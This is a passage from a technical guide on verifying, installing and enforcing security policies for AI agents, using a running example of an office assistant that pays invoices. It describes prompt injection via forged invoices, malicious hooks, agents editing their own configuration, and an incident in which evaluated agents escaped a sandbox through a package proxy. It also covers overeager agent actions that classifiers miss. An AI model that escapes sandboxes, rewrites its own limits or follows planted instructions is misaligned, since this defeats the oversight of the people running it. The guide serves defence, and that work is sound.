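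The part in square brackets is the policy, and the rest is the condition that the payee isn't approved. The solver returns "satisfiable" and an example, such as a payment of 50 to THIEF-999. This counterexample shows that the rule for small payments lacks a condition on the account.

Suppose the author limits that rule to BOLT-002. The question becomes:

[(*a* = ACME-001 ∧ *m* ≤ 2000) ∨ (*a* = BOLT-002 ∧ *m* ≤ 50)] ∧ *a* ≠ ACME-001 ∧ *a* ≠ BOLT-002

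The policy now allows payments to only two accounts, and the last two conditions exclude both. No values can satisfy the whole formula, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". The invariant therefore holds for every account and every amount.

This invariant would also reject the forged-invoice update that Progent accepts as a narrowing.

But a policy that blocks every payment also satisfies the invariant, so the owner should list some calls that must stay possible, such as paying Acme 500, and have the program confirm that the policy allows them.

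### ActGov's check on policy updates

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a solver to decide whether a model's changes to a policy are ready to install. It describes each proposed tool call with a record whose fields have a limited set of values. For instance, the origin of an argument must be one of six values, including "explicit user target", "untrusted injected content" and "unknown".

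A model drafts rules over these records, using the tool specifications, examples of ordinary tasks and attacks that got through earlier versions. The solver then searches for a record *r* and a decision *v* such that:

Domain(*r*) ∧ *P*(*r*, *v*) ∧ ¬*A*(*r*, *v*)

In words, *r* is a possible record, the policy *P* gives it the decision *v*, and that decision breaks the security requirement *A*. If the solver finds such a case, the model has to revise the policy. The system installs the policy only when the solver returns "unsatisfiable" for every requirement.

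In the main experiments, GPT-5.5 refined the rules over ten rounds and people reviewed them. Zhang and colleagues used half of the attack cases to develop the rules and the other half to test them. On AgentDojo, no attack succeeded against any of the four agent models. On AgentDyn, a benchmark in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions from third parties, at most 0.7% succeeded. But even without the rules, only 3–7% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 4–11% on AgentDyn.

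The policies were less successful at preserving ordinary work. The table shows the results on AgentDyn with DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent:

| Policy | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 8.6% |
| Ten rounds, with human review | 60.0% | 0.7% |
| Five automatic rounds, less data | 53.3% | 0.7% |
| Developed for AgentDojo instead | 10.0% | 0.0% |

DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the rules for the five automatic rounds. When two other models wrote them, benign utility was only 28–32%. The solver guarantees that a policy meets the security requirements, but not that the policy is useful. A policy developed for other tasks blocked nearly everything. Zhang and colleagues didn't test their system with the solver turned off, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

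The guarantee also depends on accurate records. While the agent works, a language model fills in some of their fields, including where an argument came from. If it labels a thief's account number as the user's choice, the policy may allow the payment even though the solver found no fault in the rules.

### Contracts for policy code

When a model writes rules as ordinary program code, a contract can play the role of the invariant. A contract states what must be true before the code runs and what must be true afterwards. Logicians write this as {*C*pre} *p* {*C*post}, meaning that if program *p* starts when *C*pre is true, *C*post will be true when it finishes. As an illustration, the code that checks payments for the office assistant might have this contract:

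```
before: amount >= 0
after:  if the result is "allow", account is in the approved list
```

VeriGuard, a system from Google, has a model write both the policy code and the contract. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, describe three stages of checking:

1. A model looks for ambiguities in the user's request and asks the user about them. If no user is available, it chooses the most plausible interpretation.
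2. A model writes tests, and the system revises the code until it passes them or reaches a limit on attempts.
3. A program called Nagini tries to prove that the code meets the contract. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another revision.

On Agent Security Bench, which includes prompt injection and attacks on an agent's memory, VeriGuard reduced the average attack success rate from 50–64% to zero with all four models tested. This is weak evidence that the proof helped, because asking a language model whether each action complied with the policy also reduced the rate to zero. But VeriGuard blocked less legitimate work. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks under VeriGuard and 40.2% when a language model judged each action.

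Miculicich and colleagues also added VeriGuard's stages one at a time. The attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof, so this benchmark can't show whether the proof improves security. The proof may still matter for rare inputs that neither the tests nor the attacks cover.

The contract itself may be wrong, since a model writes it from the same request as the code. If the model interprets "approved" as "has been paid before", the code can satisfy the contract and still enforce the wrong rule. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the user must check whether the contract matches what they meant. VeriGuard also uses a language model at run time to extract the values the code checks, and the proof doesn't cover that step.

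### Proving that the enforcement point applies the rules

Even a correct policy gives no protection if the program that applies it has a bug. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, address this by writing both the policies and the program that applies them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. Their program allows a call only if all four of these conditions hold:

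- At least one rule permits the call.
- The call meets every requirement that applies to it.
- No rule forbids it.
- No error occurred while the program evaluated the rules.

The last condition prevents a call from being allowed just because data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a payment if the account is not on a blocklist, but the call doesn't include an account number. A poorly written program might find no match on the list and allow the payment. LeanGuard treats the missing number as an error and refuses the call.

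Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as a rule requiring the agent to read an order before changing it. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of such rules separately in temporal logic, a form of logic for statements about time. They proved that the program's decision matches this definition for every possible history. Lean checks the proofs once, when someone builds the policy, so checking them doesn't slow down the agent.

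On tau2-bench, agents without LeanGuard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbids, and agents with it made none. Agents completed 72.7% of tasks without any protection. They completed 70.9% when LeanGuard's refusals included the broken rule and a suggestion for what to do, which was not a statistically significant drop. When the refusals included neither, agents completed 68.9%, a statistically significant drop.

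The program can also search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. In a replay of 252 refusals caused by a wrong argument, it found an acceptable change for 88, typically in 2 milliseconds. The agents never received these suggestions, so the effect on completed work is unknown.

Sankar and colleagues also ran LeanGuard on DTap, a platform for testing attacks on agents. Direct prompt injection, in which the hostile instruction is in the prompt itself, succeeded 57.9% of the time without LeanGuard and 5.9% with it. But benign utility fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because the researchers let the agents read data but not change it. This restriction also partly explains the low attack rate. The telephone tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, benign utility stayed at about 75%, while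 the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

The proofs don't show that the policy is right. A model drafted the tau2-bench rules and people corrected them by hand. Sankar and colleagues warn that the proofs can't detect mistakes made in this process. They also used a language model to judge whether the agents had broken the original written policy. It reported violations in 6.5% of conversations under LeanGuard with feedback, and in 9.7% without LeanGuard. Some of these reports were wrong, but others involved requirements that the formal rules had left out.

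### Hand-written gates

Rules written by people need checking too. For *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) wrote four small programs, called gates, for the airline in tau2-bench. Each gate enforces one requirement by comparing a proposed change with the airline's database. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed almost the same gain.

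The gates help because the airline's tools carry out forbidden changes without reporting an error. One test customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy doesn't allow. The cancellation gate reads the booking's real details from the database, so it blocks the cancellation despite the lie. In the shop, whose tools have their own checks, a similar set of gates brought no improvement.

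Reddy and colleagues then compared each refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a refusal as wrong if the solution includes the blocked change. They did this for the four gates and for a fifth, about basic economy tickets, which they had tried but not included:

| Gate | Refusals | Wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 0 |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 20 |
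| Baggage allowance | 42 | 40 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 3 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 0 |

The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, although people had written it and the overall results looked good. Of all the gates, only the cancellation gate lowered task success when removed. A company won't have reference solutions for its own work, but it could have someone review a sample of each rule's refusals in a replay.

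The gates also fail open if they crash, which Reddy and colleagues chose to avoid blocking legitimate work.

Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with 16 rules they wrote by hand. The agent completed 47.6% of tasks with the compiled rules and 42.8% with the hand-written ones, a statistically significant difference. How often it completed the same task five times in a row did not differ significantly. On this evidence, rules that a model drafts and a program checks can be about as good as rules written by hand.

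### What no check can settle

No program can determine whether an invariant matches what the owner wants. Suppose the solver confirms that the office assistant can pay only approved accounts. The assistant could still pay Acme twice, or pay Bolt for Acme's invoice. The solver wouldn't report either payment as an error, because the invariant restricts only who may receive money.

A written policy can also have more than one reasonable meaning. Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 159 of the airline and shop agents' changes, and its verdicts differed from those of their hand-written rules in 77 cases. Claude made factual mistakes in 30 of these, and the rules were wrong in three. Another 43 depended on how one reads the requirement for customer confirmation. In 24 of those, it was unclear whether a customer who says "yes" to a list of changes has confirmed all of them or only the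 next one. A solver can enforce either reading, but the company has to decide which one it meant.

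## Human review, installation and upkeep

Once the programs have checked a policy, the reviewer should focus on questions that depend on facts the programs don't have, rather than reread the syntax. These include whether ACME-001 is really Acme's account, whether the company wants a manager to approve every payment, and whether the written policy contains a requirement that is missing from the rules.

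### What experts found in rules that compiled

In *Beyond the Syntax* (Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues, 2026), ten security specialists judged model-written rules for Snort, a program that watches network traffic and raises an alert when the traffic matches a rule. Snort rules detect attacks rather than limit an agent, but the order of work is the same as for agent rules. A model drafts a rule, software checks that it compiles, and an expert decides whether to install it.

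The researchers gave 27 open models a description of a network, its known vulnerabilities and, in some runs, sample code that exploits them. If a draft didn't compile, the model got the error message and tried again. Of 2,871 drafts that looked like Snort rules, 1,863 compiled in the end. On one of the networks, the best model, Llama 3.3 70B, eventually got 87% of its rules to compile, but only 22% compiled at the first attempt.

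For the expert study, the researchers used rules from another large model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, after removing those with obviously invented values. They contacted 137 people, and ten completed the survey. Each participant saw four rules, along with a map of the network and its vulnerabilities. Participants said whether they would adopt each rule and how confident they were, and estimated the work needed to repair any rule they rejected.

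The participants accepted a rule in 15 of 40 judgements (37.5%). One rule watched the wrong port for the program it was meant to protect. Another looked for file-sharing traffic, although its alert message described an attack on remote logins. Participants most often complained that the rules were too general and would raise alerts about normal traffic. They rated the repair work 4.25 on a five-point scale, and one wrote that an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from the beginning.

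Participants gave the system 67 out of 100 for usability, but only 2.0 out of 5 for trust in a mode that would install its rules automatically. The paper reports a mean of 4.3 for the need to keep a person involved, although the answers in its table average 3.2.

The experts' trust matched their opinion of the rules, but the study can't show whether that opinion was right, because it doesn't compare their verdicts with a test on attack traffic. Reviewers seem to have been less thorough when they had more to read. In the smallest network, seven of ten participants rejected the rule, with an average confidence of 4.0 out of 5. In the last scenario, which was more complex, six of ten accepted the rule, with an average confidence of 3.3, and several comments dealt with just one part of it. However, each scenario had only one rule, so the last rule may simply have been better.

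Experience may also matter. The four participants with at least three years' experience accepted 5 of their 16 rules, and the other six accepted 10 of their 24. The more experienced group accepted a smaller share, as expected, but the difference is far too small to prove anything with ten people.

Di Filippo and colleagues also counted invented values in the models' drafts, meaning network addresses that weren't in the supplied information and vulnerabilities unrelated to it. These appeared in 2.81% of rules when the model had no exploit code and in 12.91% when it did. One likely reason is that exploit code contains sample addresses, which the model copies into the rule. But the exploit code raised the average share of rules that compiled from 67% to 75%, so extra material can make drafts more likely to compile while adding false facts.

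A policy generator could make the same mistake if someone gives it a sample invoice and it copies the account number into the draft policy. A program can find such values by comparing every account number in the draft with the supplier register, so the reviewer can concentrate on whether the register is right.

### Approval by habit

People review a policy occasionally, but an agent that asks before each action needs approvals all day. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

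These figures are some evidence, but not proof, that people examine plans more carefully than single commands. Most commands are probably harmless, so a careful user would approve most of them too. A user may also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to security, such as wanting a different design. Anthropic published the figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Its experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence that people approve commands out of habit, because the testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

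People also write rules to get rid of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand to allow certain shell commands without a prompt. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43% had a rule such as `Bash(python:*)`, which has nearly the same effect because the agent can write a Python program to do anything a shell command could.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who made a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who made a rule gave the agent almost unlimited access to the shell. If they are shares of those who made a rule, about half of them did, which is 24% of all active users. Also, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

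Requiring too many approvals can leave an agent with fewer limits than a moderately permissive policy would have set. For example, if the office assistant's policy requires approval for every mail search, somebody may allow everything within a week.

### Asking for fewer and larger decisions

The practical response is to settle routine actions in the policy and ask a person only about the few that matter. Several products support this. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that set what its coding agent, Codex, can access for a whole task, for example letting it read a project but not edit it. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, has a beta feature that lets a project's owner set each tool once to "always allow", "always ask" or "always deny".

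Some actions still need a separate approval each time. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends this for any action that would otherwise break the sandbox's limits, such as connecting to an unlisted server. The company's security testers consider it inadequate to approve such an action once and let the agent repeat it. A tool can follow this advice and still ask for approval less often, as long as the allowlist covers ordinary work and the exceptions are rare.

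A larger decision also does more damage when it's wrong. Carelessly approving a policy may expose every later payment rather than just one, so the reviewer needs to see what the policy does. Neither Anthropic nor Di Filippo and colleagues compared different ways of presenting a policy, but the specialists rated a built-in rule tester among the most useful parts of the system, and one asked for results on sample attacks.

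A reasonable design is to show the change in access and the outcome of some sample calls, with the raw rules available underneath. The following illustration assumes that the office assistant previously had a policy that let it only search and read:

```
CHANGE IN ACCESS
  new:        pay account ACME-001, up to 2000, if you confirm
  unchanged:  search mail; read files in ~/invoices
  still off:  send mail; open web pages; delete files

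SAMPLE CALLS
  pay ACME-001, 2000              asks you
  pay ACME-001, 2001              refused
  pay THIEF-999, 50               refused
  read ~/payroll/june.xlsx        refused
  pay ACME-001, 2000, again       asks you
```

The last line shows the double-payment gap in the Acme rule. A reviewer could easily miss the gap when reading the rule, since nothing in the text is wrong, but is more likely to notice it in a list of outcomes.

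The software should get these outcomes by running the calls through the real enforcement point, with values just inside and just outside each limit. It shouldn't use a model to predict them, because reasoning models did only a little better than guessing in the tests by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers.

The confirmation prompt needs the same care. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* advises users to check that a tool call matches the task, that its file paths point to the expected folders, and that its arguments contain nothing unexpected. For `pay_invoice`, the prompt should show the supplier's registered name, the amount, the reference and any earlier payment of that invoice.

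### Keeping the policy file out of the agent's reach

If an agent can edit its own policy, an attacker who controls the agent for a few minutes can remove the limits for every later session. The first step of installation is therefore to put the policy where the agent can't change it.

NVIDIA considers it mandatory to prevent an agent from modifying its configuration files, even with the user's approval. The user should make any changes by hand. This rule covers the policy itself and the files that define a coding agent's hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events), start MCP servers or give the agent standing instructions. Hooks and server startup commands often run outside the sandbox. If an attacker adds a harmful hook to a shared code repository, it can affect everyone who copies the repository.

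In Codex, for example, the settings file `config.toml` determines the sandbox mode, which folders Codex can write to and when it must ask for approval, according to OpenAI. A guide to Codex on the documentation platform Mintlify lists two folders that stay read-only even inside a folder the agent may change. They are `.codex`, which holds Codex settings, and `.git`, which holds a project's version history and can contain hooks.

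The operating system enforces these limits. OpenAI explains that they also apply to every program that a Codex command starts, so the agent can't avoid them by writing a script.

GitLab's *Allow /tmp writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow* reports that the company's own sandbox kept its settings file in a folder that the agent could write to. Changing the file wouldn't have affected a sandbox that was already running, but GitLab's developers still considered this a security issue. A code change with the same title moved the file to a separate folder and explicitly denied the agent write access to it.

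Who can edit these files also matters. GitLab warns that a project's agent configuration can contain a setup script, which runs outside the sandbox while the user's access tokens are present. The script runs with the permissions of whoever starts the agent, not whoever wrote it, so anyone who can edit the configuration can affect what runs with a colleague's permissions.

For the office assistant, an administrator should own the policy file, and the assistant's account shouldn't be able to write to it. The supplier register needs the same protection.

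### Refusing to start without the sandbox

A sandbox may be missing even when its settings are correct. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* explains that GitLab runs agents in software containers and uses a sandbox program from Anthropic to limit their access to files and the network. If a project's container doesn't include that program, or the program lacks the system privileges it needs, the agent runs without a sandbox by default.

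The job then runs as usual, except for a warning in its log. None of the network rules apply, so the agent can reach anything the host machine can. Someone who checks only whether the job succeeded won't notice that the rules weren't applied.

An administrator can select "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable" (GitLab calls a run of the agent a flow). Jobs without the sandbox then fail with an error, and a project can't turn the requirement off in its own settings. But GitLab points out that the check looks for a command called `srt`, and a project that supplies its own container or setup script controls which program has that name. Such a project could pass the check without the real sandbox.

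The sandbox is therefore another place where a policy can fail open. An administrator should test this by removing the sandbox from a copy of the system and confirming that the office assistant refuses to start.

### Testing from inside

A reviewer can't establish what an agent can reach just by reading its settings, because the settings interact. In Codex, for example, a list of permitted domains takes effect only if both network access and a separate proxy feature are on. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that with network access on and the proxy off, the agent has unrestricted outbound access, unless an administrator's separate requirements apply.

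Products called "sandboxes" also have very different defaults. *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a guide from the software vendor Aident, gives the example of Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes, which by default blocks private networks but allows connections to the public internet.

The guide recommends testing in a disposable environment without real credentials, and connecting only to servers that the tester controls. A basic test could work as follows:

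1. Start a shell with the same account and sandbox as the agent.
2. Connect to a permitted server. This should work, because otherwise the blocked connections in the next step might only mean that the network is down.
3. Connect to a test server that isn't on the list. This should fail, and the server's own log should show no request.
4. Try to read a dummy file in a protected folder and to change a copy of the policy file in its normal location. Both attempts should fail.
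5. Repeat the attempts from a script that starts a second program.

The last step checks that the limits apply to every program the agent starts. The dummy files should stand in for what an attacker would want. The University of Cambridge notes that a machine used for software operations usually holds cloud credentials, login keys and access to production systems.

For the office assistant, the tester should try to open `~/payroll`, contact an unlisted server and edit the supplier register. The tester should repeat these attempts after any change to the container or the sandbox program, since GitLab's example shows that a new container can remove the sandbox entirely.

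### What an allowed service can reach

A connection test shows which services an agent can contact, but not what those services can connect to. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) illustrates this with a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their sandbox. The sandbox had no direct internet access, but it allowed connections to a package proxy, a server that downloads software for other machines. The agents exploited flaws in the proxy and used its internet connection.

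Administrators usually judge each entry on an allowlist by what data could leave through it. GitLab argues that they should also consider what an agent could reach if it took control of the service. It makes four recommendations:

- Block the service's functions that the agent doesn't need, such as administration pages.
- Restrict the service's own outbound connections.
- Monitor it for unusual traffic, such as large outgoing transfers.
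- Secure it as though it were directly on the internet.

Suppose `read_file` converts invoices to text with an internal program that downloads any images a document links to. The policy forbids `fetch_url`, but a hostile invoice can still cause a web request through the converter. Blocking the converter's outbound connections prevents this without changing the agent's policy.

A rule that allows access to a service may permit too much even if the service works properly. GitLab offers a list, off by default, of more than 100 domains that developers commonly need. The list includes cloud storage services where anyone can open an account, so when it is on, an agent could send private data to someone else's account without exploiting any flaw. GitLab warns about this risk in its documentation.

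### From trial to enforcement

A log-only trial tests rules on current work, as replay tests them on old sessions. The enforcement point records each call it would refuse but lets the call through, and someone then marks each recorded refusal as right or wrong.

A policy in log-only mode doesn't protect anything, so the trial should apply only to the new rules, while the old restrictions and the confirmation for payments stay in force. The trial should also have an end date, or the policy may never take effect. A trial without attacks can't show that the rules are strict enough, so the tester should plant some e-mails containing attacks in a test account.

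Like replay, a trial can't show how the assistant responds to a refusal. So after the trial, the company could enforce the policy for a few users first and see whether the assistant recovers when it is refused, for example by asking for a missing account number.

Once the policy is in force, a change that widens access should require approval from someone other than the person requesting it. A change that narrows access usually shouldn't, so that staff can cut off a tool immediately during an attack. Progent's solver can distinguish the two kinds of change for rules about tool arguments, but GitLab's network settings achieve much the same more simply. In strict mode, a project can add to the administrator's list of blocked domains, but the software ignores any domains the project tries to allow.

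GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* explains that a project's network rules are in a file covered by the usual code approval process. The file can also contain the setup script that runs outside the sandbox. A change that blocks one more domain but also edits the script isn't a narrowing, so reviewers should classify a change by everything it touches. Narrower rules must still satisfy the invariants because, as with the forged invoice, a narrowing can favour an attacker.

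The company should review the policy whenever a tool, a connected service or the sandbox software changes. For tools, a program can save the schemas the reviewer approved and compare them with the current ones each time the agent connects. If a schema is new or different, the software should refuse calls to that tool until someone has reclassified it. But this comparison doesn't detect changes to a tool's code if the supplier leaves its description the same.

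### Tools whose behaviour is unknown

A prototype from Brown University tries to establish what a tool does from its code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, use the example of a tool that writes a file, as its description promises, but also reports usage data to another server. Their method has four steps:

1. A program analyses the tool's code and lists every kind of effect it could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network.
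2. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each effect. This sandbox accepts limits for a single call, such as the folder in which the tool may write.
3. A second analysis checks that no effect bypasses these sandboxes and that the tool's code can't alter the limits.
4. When the agent wants to use the tool, the user's software compares the list of effects with the policy. It then refuses the call or sends it with the appropriate limits.

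The small sandboxes are necessary because code analysis alone is too cautious. It can show that a tool writes files, but usually not where, because each call specifies the location.

The researchers tested the method on recorded sessions from three situations: saving a secret key in a settings file, working on confidential code, and publishing a project. Each situation had one version with only intended effects and one with an unwanted effect, such as publishing the key.

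| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around all tools | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Code analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The result is promising, but it covers only six cases that the researchers chose. They also assumed that each request already had a correct policy, so they did not test whether a model could write one.

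The larger problem is that the method needs the supplier's cooperation. The developer has to modify the tool, run the analysis and share the result. The user's software must also verify that the supplier's server runs the analysed code, and the server needs special security features for this. Adam and colleagues built the prototype for tools written in the programming language Rust and expect more false alarms with Python and JavaScript, which many tool developers use.

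The method could therefore help a company check its own tools or those of a willing supplier, particularly for careless mistakes. It offers little help with an unfamiliar tool from someone who won't share or change the code. It also limits web access by domain, so it could confirm that `pay_invoice` contacts only the payment company, but it couldn't check what the payment company does with the request. For tools like these, the remaining options are to test them against simulated services, restrict what their process can reach, and give them as little private data as possible.

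### An acceptance checklist for the office assistant

This example applies the checks to the policy for "pay the Acme invoice that came by e-mail". Two items are unresolved, so the company shouldn't install the policy yet.

| Check | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool has a rule | All six tools have one | Pass |
| Fixed values match trusted records | ACME-001 and the limit of 2000 match the supplier register | Pass |
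| A person has confirmed the facts | The accountant called Acme on a known number to check the account | Pass |
| The invariants hold | The solver finds no payment to an unregistered account, and a payment of 500 to Acme remains possible | Pass |
| Ordinary work still succeeds | Replay and a two-week log-only trial show no wrong refusals | Pass |
| The reviewer has seen sample calls | The assistant can pay the same invoice twice | **Open:** limit it to one payment per invoice |
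| The agent can't change its limits | Test edits to the policy and the supplier register fail | Pass |
| The agent won't start without its sandbox | A copy without the sandbox stops with an error | Pass |
| Tests from inside match the policy | A script can't read `~/payroll` or contact an unlisted test server | Pass |
| Allowed services have their own limits | The invoice converter can still download images from the web | **Open:** block its outbound connections |
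| Unfamiliar tools have had a trial run | `pay_invoice` sent only the expected data to a simulated payment service | Pass |
| Changes have an owner | The finance manager approves wider access, and the software refuses new or altered tools until someone reviews them | Pass |

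## Letting a model approve each action

Some decisions are hard to write into a policy in advance. A coding agent may run hundreds of different shell commands in an afternoon, and whether it should delete a folder can depend on something the user typed an hour earlier. A run-time judge can account for both because it receives part of the session along with each proposed action. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer a judge in their coding agents to replace most of the user's approvals.

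### Auto mode in Claude Code

Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and in August 2026 made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its paid plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, while automated runs with no user present start in manual mode.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* divides actions into three tiers:

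1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. So does anything that matches one of the user's own narrow "allow" rules.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run without a check, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, which is the judge. This includes shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools.

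Auto mode applies the user's fixed permission rules before the classifier. It ignores very broad "allow" rules, such as one for all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, a model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same input again and reasons before it answers. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 actions from its own staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted:

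| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from talking the classifier into a bad decision and keeps an attacker's text in a file or web page from reaching the classifier directly. Anthropic also tried including both, and the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

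However, the classifier can't check where a value came from. A classifier like this for the office assistant would receive the request to pay Acme and the proposed payment, but not the invoice, so it couldn't tell Acme's account number from a forger's.

A separate check screens tool results for planted instructions before the agent reads them. If it finds something suspicious, it adds a warning for the agent.

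In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. *Ajar* (2026), an independent test of defences for agents, also found that the user's words strongly influence the decision. When the researchers put the instruction for a call in the user's input, auto mode allowed every call they presented. Users mostly want this, but it could be dangerous if someone pastes a stranger's e-mail into a request.

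Anthropic has since added hard denials, which apply even if the user asks for the action. They cover sending code or secrets to outside parties, and an organisation can add its own. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Hard denials prevent the classifier from allowing an action because it misjudged the user's consent, but it still has to detect that a command would send secrets out.

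When the classifier refuses an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

### Auto-review in Codex

Codex runs anything its sandbox permits without review. When the agent asks to go outside the sandbox, a second agent decides on the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the kinds of request handled this way, including blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites.

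The reviewer also handles calls to outside tools if the tool's risk hints or the user's settings require approval. If a supplier falsely marks a tool as "read-only", its calls could therefore bypass the reviewer.

Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, though not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. In the Acme case, such a reviewer could compare the payment with the invoice, but an attacker could also use a forged invoice to influence the reviewer.

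After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to seek the same result by another route. It stops the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. The user can then approve one refused action for a single retry. The retry still goes through the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this worked inside OpenAI. In the paper's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

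On synthetic tests, the reviewer refused 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection. The second figure covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. It falls to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider many of those misses too minor to matter. They also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security.

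### When the policy is a prompt

Both products use policy-as-prompt, in which the rules are written instructions to the judge. Auto mode's instructions are fixed except for three parts that the user can change: which systems to trust, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. The default has more than twenty block rules. OpenAI publishes Codex's default policy, and a company can replace the organisation-specific section. Both vendors advise users to start from the default text instead of writing their own.

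For the office assistant, part of such a policy might look like this illustration:

```
TRUST:   the supplier register and the payment records.
BLOCK:   paying an invoice that the user did not ask to pay.
BLOCK:   telling a supplier about the company's other suppliers.
ALLOW:   asking a supplier to send a missing invoice again.
CONSENT: "deal with this" is not permission to pay.
```

The last line would be very hard to write as a condition on a tool's arguments, because people can give or withhold permission in so many ways. But no solver can search this text for a payment it allows by mistake. The only way to find out what the judge will do is to try it on many cases, and the results may change when the vendor updates the model.

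Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, show what a judge can gain from reading the conversation. On tau2-bench's airline tasks, their judge receives the airline's policy and a model-written checklist for the tool as well as the dialogue. For each requirement, it states whether the agent has met it, and then it allows the call or tells the agent what is missing. In each test, the same model served as both agent and judge. The table shows the share of tasks that the agent completed correctly in all four attempts:

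| Model | No judge | With judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

Most of the improvement came from tasks where the agent should refuse the customer. With the judge, all three models got every one of these tasks right in all four attempts. On tasks that required a change, only Claude improved, and only slightly.

In a version of the test without the checklist, the researchers removed the dialogue from the judge's input. The judge then blocked every change in all 104 runs that required one, because its input no longer showed whether the customer had agreed to anything.

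The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a customer's "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead" because the reply wasn't simply "yes". It also accepted the agent's claim that a gift card would cover a $192 price difference, but the card's balance was too low and the airline's system rejected the payment. A program that looked up the balance would have got this right every time.

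### Anthropic's tests of August 2026

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it published several tests comparing auto mode with manual approval and with Codex. Anthropic ran or commissioned all of the tests.

In the largest, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent in a test environment. At one point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission prompt. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the classifier alone caught 800 commands and the tester alone caught six, which is enough to fill in the rest:

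| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier and the tester missed the same 110 commands. Requiring approval from both would have stopped the other 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier stopped alone.

The testers also caught only 5.2% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. Some of the commands may have been hard for both to recognize as harmful.

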